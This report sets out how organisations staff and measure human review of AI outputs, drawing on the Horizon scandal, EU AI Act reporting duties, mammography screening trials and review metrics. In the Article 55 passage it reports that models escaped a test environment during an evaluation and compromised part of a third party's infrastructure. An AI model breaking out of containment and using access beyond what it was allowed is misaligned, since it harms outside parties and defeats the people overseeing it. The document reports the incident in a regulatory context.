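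In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court held that bugs in Horizon could cause, and had caused, shortfalls in branch accounts, and that its early version was not remotely robust. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. The chair of the public inquiry, Sir Wyn Williams, concluded that Post Office employees "knew or at the least should have known" that the system could make errors, as quoted in Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”*. Volume 1 of the inquiry's report covers compensation and the human impact. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) treats what senior executives at the Post Office and Fujitsu knew, and when, as a separate topic. The chair of the Post Office (2025), Nigel Railton, apologised and said that the Post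 Office "did not listen to postmasters".

Subpostmasters had already spoken up, so a course on speaking up would have changed very little. They needed someone independent of the Post Office to report to, access to the records, and someone with a duty to compare their cases.

### Reporting outside the organisation

A company has to report some errors to outsiders, who may include a customer who relied on a wrong report, the supplier of the AI system, an insurer or a regulator. In the European Union, Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers are the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, and the organisations that use it are deployers.

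A serious incident is a system malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A hiring system that unlawfully rejects women would probably qualify. A misread invoice would not, and reading invoices is not a high-risk use.

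The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within these limits:

| Incident | Latest report after the provider or deployer becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, and until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The employee who saves the log before correcting the account number likewise preserves evidence of what went wrong. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. Providers whose system runs on their own general-purpose model usually report to the EU's AI Office instead, under amendments described in Osborne Clarke's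 *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Those amendments have made it unclear whether Article 73 binds anyone yet. The Act began to apply generally on 2 August 2026, and the amendments do not postpone the chapter containing Article 73, so read literally, the duty is in force. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not yet apply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives their new start dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A provider could argue that no system is legally high-risk before those dates.

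Deployers must tell the provider about a serious incident immediately, which the Commission interprets in its draft guidance as within 24 hours, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). This duty is in a postponed part of the Act, so for now a provider may depend on its contracts or its customers' goodwill to hear about incidents.

The Commission published the draft guidance for consultation in September 2025, along with a reporting template. According to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* (2025), the template has sections for administrative information, data about the system, a description of the incident, a preliminary analysis and further comments. A company that keeps internal reports like the one about the £5,000 payment would already have much of this information.

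Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise the draft for assuming that one system causes one incident on one occasion. They cite pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that raised prices by reacting to one another, though none malfunctioned. The draft could also fail to cover many small errors that add up to serious harm. Horizon's shortfalls accumulated this way, although the Act would probably not have covered Horizon, which was conventional accounting software.

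Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty under Article 55. The Commission has said that such a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed this to the AI Office and the public. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that this incident was reportable but future ones may not be.

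These duties fall on companies. An employee whose managers refuse to act on a serious concern may have to report it outside the company herself. The EU's whistleblower directive prohibits employers from retaliating against people who report through the proper channels, and the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act. She would still need to show what she saw and whom she told, so she should keep a dated record of her reports and the replies, within the company's confidentiality rules.

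## Staffing and organising review

An employee can escalate an error only if she has time to find it. Suppose a full check of one invoice, covering the amount, cost category, supplier and bank details, takes three minutes. Checking 1,000 invoices a week would then take 50 hours. One employee who works 35 hours a week and does nothing else could fully check 700 of them, or spend 2 minutes and 6 seconds on each of the 1,000.

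Following up doubtful entries takes more time. At an error rate of 2%, a reviewer who catches 70% of wrong entries and flags 5% of correct ones raises 63 flags a week. If each takes ten minutes to settle, they add 10.5 hours and bring the weekly total to 60.5. Two full-time reviewers could do this with less than ten hours to spare between them. A company with only one reviewer must let her check faster, give her fewer invoices or get her help. If nobody decides, she will probably check faster, because she can do that without asking anyone.

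Full review can also use up most of the time the AI saves. If entering an invoice by hand takes four minutes, entering all 1,000 takes 67 hours, only about six more than reviewing the AI's work. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall of George Washington University describes a more extreme hypothetical case, in which an agent prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person spends 11 hours verifying them. He warns that companies under commercial pressure may report the three minutes and leave out the time spent checking.

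### Which invoices to check

A company that cannot check everything can check the riskiest items, a random sample or some of both. Suppose software picks out 200 of a week's 1,000 invoices as higher-risk, such as large bills, bills from new suppliers and smudged scans. These 200 contain 14 of the week's 20 errors, and the other 800 contain six. The reviewer catches 70% of the errors in the invoices she opens.

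| Plan | Invoices checked | Hours, without follow-up | Errors found on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 1,000 | 50 | 14 |
| Random sample of all invoices | 300 | 15 | 4.2 |
| Higher-risk invoices only | 200 | 10 | 9.8 |
| Higher-risk invoices and a random 100 of the others | 300 | 15 | 10.3 |

Sampling the low-risk invoices lets a reviewer notice when they are no longer low-risk. In an ordinary week, she spends five extra hours on the sample and finds only half an extra error on average. But if an update makes the system misread 5% of the low-risk invoices, they will contain 40 errors instead of six. A reviewer who opens only the higher-risk invoices will find none of these errors, and her results will look as good as before.

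With a sample of 100, she has a 97% chance of finding at least one error in the first week after the update. But she would also find at least one in about 41% of ordinary weeks, so the company needs a higher threshold for raising the alarm. She would find three or more in fewer than 2% of ordinary weeks. After the update, she would have a 68% chance of finding that many in any one week, and a 90% chance of doing so at least once in two weeks.

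The company should keep the results for the two groups separate, because combining them would overstate the error rate. The 300 invoices in the last plan contain 14.75 errors on average, or 4.9%, while the true error rate is 2%. Each error in the low-risk sample represents eight in the whole low-risk group.

The right amount of review may also depend on how busy the reviewer is. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes a system for submarine technicians who watch for cyberattacks alongside other duties. Software would estimate the technician's workload from signs such as the number of nearby vessels and recent manoeuvres. It would then handle each alert alone, request a check of the riskiest step, request a full audit or refer the alert to experts ashore. Fewer low-value alerts would reach the technician in busy periods.

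Such a system could teach people to approve whatever it sends them. Conklin and colleagues therefore want it to record every alert it handles alone and regularly send some of them for compulsory review. They have not yet tested the design. An accounts department could similarly check fewer low-risk invoices when they pile up at the end of the month, then sample the ones it skipped later.

### Outcome evidence from breast screening

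The best evidence on how to allocate reviewers comes from mammography. Many screening programmes require two radiologists to read every examination independently, with a consensus meeting or an arbitrator where necessary, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. In MASAI, the large Swedish trial that found more cancers with AI support, an AI system instead rated the risk of each examination and sent low- and intermediate-risk ones to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. It also gave the radiologists decision support as they read.

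*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader. Every 100 examinations therefore needed roughly 110 readings instead of 200, which accounts for the 44% reduction in workload.

A screening programme that uses fewer human readings might miss more cancers, and these may take years to appear. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares rates of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed between rounds or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard double reading, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial required that AI support not increase interval cancers by more than 20%. AI-supported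 screening met this requirement because the upper end of the interval is an 18% increase, but the result does not establish that it reduced interval cancers.

AI-supported screening also detected more of the cancers, 80.5% compared with 73.8%, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women, the same as standard reading. This is strong evidence that an organisation can reduce review without missing more if it assigns second readers to the higher-risk cases. However, a radiologist still read every examination, so the trial does not justify leaving 700 invoices unopened. The trial also tested the new allocation of readers and the decision support together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

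Routine screening in Denmark and Germany found more cancers with AI. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens while the reading workload fell by a third. In a German study of more than 460,000 women, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither study randomly assigned women to AI-supported reading, so other differences may explain part of the gains.

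### Second readers

A second reader is most useful when she has not seen the first reader's verdict. If the screen already shows "approved", she may defer to the first reader much as reviewers defer to an AI system. Software can hide the first verdict until she has entered her own.

The company also has to decide what to do when reviewers disagree. The table shows two simple rules for reviewers who each catch 70% of errors and flag 5% of correct entries, assuming their mistakes are independent.

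| Rule | Errors caught, out of 20 | Correct entries flagged, out of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 14 | 49 |
| Two reviewers, and one flag is enough | 18.2 | 96 |
| Two reviewers, and both must flag | 9.8 | 2.5 |

Two reviewers catch fewer errors than one if both must flag an error before anyone acts on it. Acting when either reviewer flags an error catches more errors but nearly doubles the false alarms, which is why screening programmes hold consensus meetings. Reviewers also tend to find some of the same errors difficult, so adding a second one usually helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. Germany's breast cancer screening programme detected only 70–72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, even though two readers checked each mammogram, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

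The same paper describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which AI acted as a third reader. Two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score exceeded a set limit, the examination went to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had selected it. This worked better than double reading alone. An AI system used this way can flag a suspicious examination that both radiologists missed, but it can't lead either of them to dismiss a suspicion during the first reading.

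A second check of all 1,000 invoices would take another 50 hours. Giving a second reader only the 200 higher-risk ones would take ten.

### Separating the reviewer from the producer

The person who wrote the AI system's instructions should not be the only one to approve its output, because they may miss a problem in the output that they also missed when writing the instructions. Reviewers also need some protection from deadline pressure, because an employee whose bonus depends on sending the report by noon has a reason not to find errors just before then.

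Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Controls such as independent judges who read the unused evidence might have caught most of the errors. However, an AI model made these assessments from the logs, and nobody reran the tasks with such judges to test whether they would help.

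It also supports putting checkpoints early, because the typical error entered 18% of the way through a run, long before its effects became visible.

### Rotation, expert help and careers

The evidence for the next three practices is mostly opinion. In American Banker, the consultant Leigh Coney recommends rotating reviews among teams, appointing a weekly "AI skeptic" to look for verification errors, and occasionally bringing in outside experts. He argues that familiarity makes reviewers complacent. But a reviewer who knows the cleaning firm always bills £920 will notice a bill for £290 at once, while a newcomer might not. A sensible compromise is to keep one experienced reviewer on the invoices and change the other every few months.

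Shift length is harder to settle. Bainbridge's half-hour limit concerns passive monitoring, so it may not apply to checking invoices. A company can look for its own limit by comparing how many seeded errors its reviewers catch, as a group, in the first and last hours of a shift. In the meantime, alternating invoices with other work is a simple precaution.

An expert on call needs time set aside too. If six of the 63 weekly flags each require 20 minutes from a senior accountant, the company should reserve two hours of her week and name a deputy. In the submarine design, experts ashore are unavailable when the vessel cannot communicate. Offices have the same problem when the only person who understands a forecasting method is on holiday, and the safe rule is to hold the forecast until that person or a deputy can review it.

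Review also has to be a job that capable people want. A partner at the consulting firm KPMG in India, writing in Business Today, argues that reviewer roles seem to offer little career value and so fail to attract the people whose judgement they need. He recommends credentials, visibility and a path into roles in risk, product design or AI governance. Hall says people stay alert more easily when they feel the AI is helping them with work that is still theirs.

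This is plausible, though neither offers a test of it. The main difficulty is that nobody sees the errors a good reviewer prevents, such as a wrong payment. An employer could let reviewers help change the process, so that the person who keeps finding misread decimal points can also specify the fix. Reviewers who understand how the system fails would also be good candidates to train newcomers, who now have fewer junior tasks to learn from.

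### How many workers check

TechRadar's *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'* reports a survey of 2,000 British workers in which 24% verified AI-generated answers before proceeding and 39% had acted on an answer that turned out to be inaccurate or unsuitable. Only 16% received AI training related to their role, and 35% had received no AI training or guidance. Censuswide ran the survey for O'Reilly, which sells workplace training and so benefits from the conclusion that workers need more of it. The 24% figure also covers answers of every kind, though checking a payment matters more than checking a suggested email greeting.

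The Work AI Institute's respondents, by contrast, said they spent more than a third of their time with AI supervising and correcting it. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so both may be right. A minority may do most of the checking, or workers may spend hours repairing obvious failures while accepting answers that look finished.

Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance products to banks, asked 230 American bank professionals which human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safety framework. Automation bias came first with 34%, followed by misaligned incentives with 27% and a skills gap with 21%. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at the company, told American Banker that people rewarded for speed will probably defer to the AI. The survey measured what worried respondents, not how often their reviewers missed errors.

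In cybersecurity, the number of alerts alone can overwhelm reviewers. According to a 2023 report by the security company Vectra AI, cited by Conklin and colleagues, security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67% of them.

Checking may also decline because people copy one another. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated 400 workers who could do a task alone, accept an AI's answer or verify it. When they could see colleagues accepting answers unchecked, a measure of harmful reliance rose from about 0.3 to 0.5. Making verification visible reversed the effect. Biswas built in the assumption that seeing colleagues skip checks makes skipping more attractive, so the result is not evidence that real offices work this way. Still, displaying who checked each report and what they opened takes little effort.

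### What to measure

Managers need to know whether review is working, but each of the obvious measures can mislead them.

| Measure | How it can mislead | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate, the share of outputs a reviewer changes or rejects | She may be overriding the wrong ones | The share of overrides that a second person upholds |
| Time per item | An open invoice is not necessarily one she is reading | Hit rate on seeded errors |
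| Number of escalations | More may mean worse outputs or more willing staff | The outcome of each and the time to a decision |
| Errors found later | Nobody counts the errors that nobody finds | A fresh check of approved items against original documents |

The override rate is a poor measure of both the system's accuracy and the reviewer's, although software can calculate it automatically. With her usual hit and false alarm rates, the reviewer overrides 6.3% of entries when the system's error rate is 2%. If the error rate falls to 0.2% and her hit and false alarm rates stay the same, she still overrides 5.1%, so a manager watching the override rate would hardly notice the improvement. Another reviewer who rejected 20 correct entries out of 1,000 and approved all 20 wrong ones would have an override rate of 2%, the same as the system's original error rate.

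Time per item is more useful as a warning sign than as a target. Someone who approves 40 invoices in a minute cannot have opened them all. But if a manager requires three minutes on each, a reviewer can leave the page open without reading it. An average also doesn't show how reviewers divide their time, and they may be right to spend an hour on one unusual contract and 30 seconds on a routine bill.

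Even small suspicions can be worth escalating, so how long reviewers wait for an answer matters more than what share of their escalations prove right. An escalation process with a median wait of four days does not protect payments that go out daily.

Errors found after approval are the measure closest to what the company cares about, as interval cancers are in screening. But they take time to surface, and the ones that get reported may not be representative. A supplier who receives £290 instead of £920 will complain, while one who receives £9,200 may say nothing, so a company that relies on complaints will mostly learn about underpayments. It can correct for this by having someone recheck a random sample of approved invoices each month.

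Coney also suggests asking reviewers how confident they are before and after each check. High confidence with low accuracy would suggest complacency. Confidence was a poor guide to success in the coding experiment, so confidence scores are useful only alongside a measure of accuracy.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Three articles of the Act are directly relevant to staffing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote the first and postponed the other two without changing their wording.

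| Article | Who must act | What they must do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Take measures to support their staff's AI literacy | Since February 2025, in its present form since 27 July 2026 |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | From the same dates |

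Article 4 of the AI Act used to require organisations to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The Commission proposed removing that duty, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), but the legislators softened it. Organisations must now take suitable measures, considering their staff's knowledge and the context of use, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Since general courses on AI have done little to help people find errors, a company can comply with Article 4 and still have reviewers who miss most of them.

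Under Article 14, providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that this duty falls on the provider, although the bias arises in the deployer's organisation, partly because of how that organisation works. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but it cannot give reviewers more time if the deployer allows them only 30 seconds per case. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because proving that someone relied too much on an output often requires knowing what the right decision was.

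Article 26 comes closest to covering staffing. The text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page requires deployers to monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. It sets no minimum number of reviewers or minimum review time, and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that many teams assume an organisational chart is enough to document their human oversight. A chart can show who is responsible, but records of training, workload and past interventions would be much better evidence of competence and authority.

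The rules for high-risk systems start on one of two dates, depending on the type of use. Both dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready, so The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan for another extension. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Reading invoices is not a high-risk use, so only Article 4 would cover the invoice process.

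### Green's objection and the replies

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, thinks rules like these can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people are unable to perform the oversight these policies expect. As a result, he argued, the policies legitimise faulty and controversial algorithms, because an agency can point to the person in the loop instead of fixing the system. They also give the public a false sense of security and allow vendors and agencies to avoid responsibility for the harm. In 2025 he added that overseers are "on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

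An agency that gives one employee 1,000 decisions a week can truthfully say that a human reviews every one. If a family wrongly loses a benefit, the agency can blame the employee who spent two minutes on the case. Green therefore wants the institution, rather than the individual overseer, to be the main safeguard. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and submit the justification and the evidence to democratic review.

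People can sometimes do the job, which counts against Green's pessimism about overseers. In the Swedish trial, radiologists working with AI detected more cancers without wrongly recalling more healthy women. But the programme had designed that arrangement carefully and compared it with the old one in more than 100,000 women, so the trial also supports Green's remedy, which is for agencies to produce this kind of evidence.

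Another reply is that institutions cannot replace the person who looks at individual cases. A committee can approve a benefits algorithm that is right 98% of the time, but someone must still be able to help a family whose case it gets wrong. Under Gaube and colleagues' layers of oversight, one person can correct the case while others decide whether to keep the system. The KPMG partner similarly calls human review one layer of a broader design and says it cannot make up for a weak system. Green could accept this, since he objects to treating the overseer as the main protection.

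Laux and Ruschemeier share some of his doubts but look for a remedy within the law. They ask whether the Act should regulate the risk of automation bias directly instead of only requiring awareness of it, and they want technical standards to refer to the latest research on how people work with AI. That would make it harder to present an untested reviewer as a safeguard, although a standard could still let the deployer decide the reviewer's workload.

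Before a company relies on a reviewer, it can apply Green's test to itself by measuring the share of seeded errors she catches at the workload she will have. If she catches 70% with three minutes per invoice and 30% with one minute, a company that gives her one minute should assume that she will miss 14 of the week's 20 errors.
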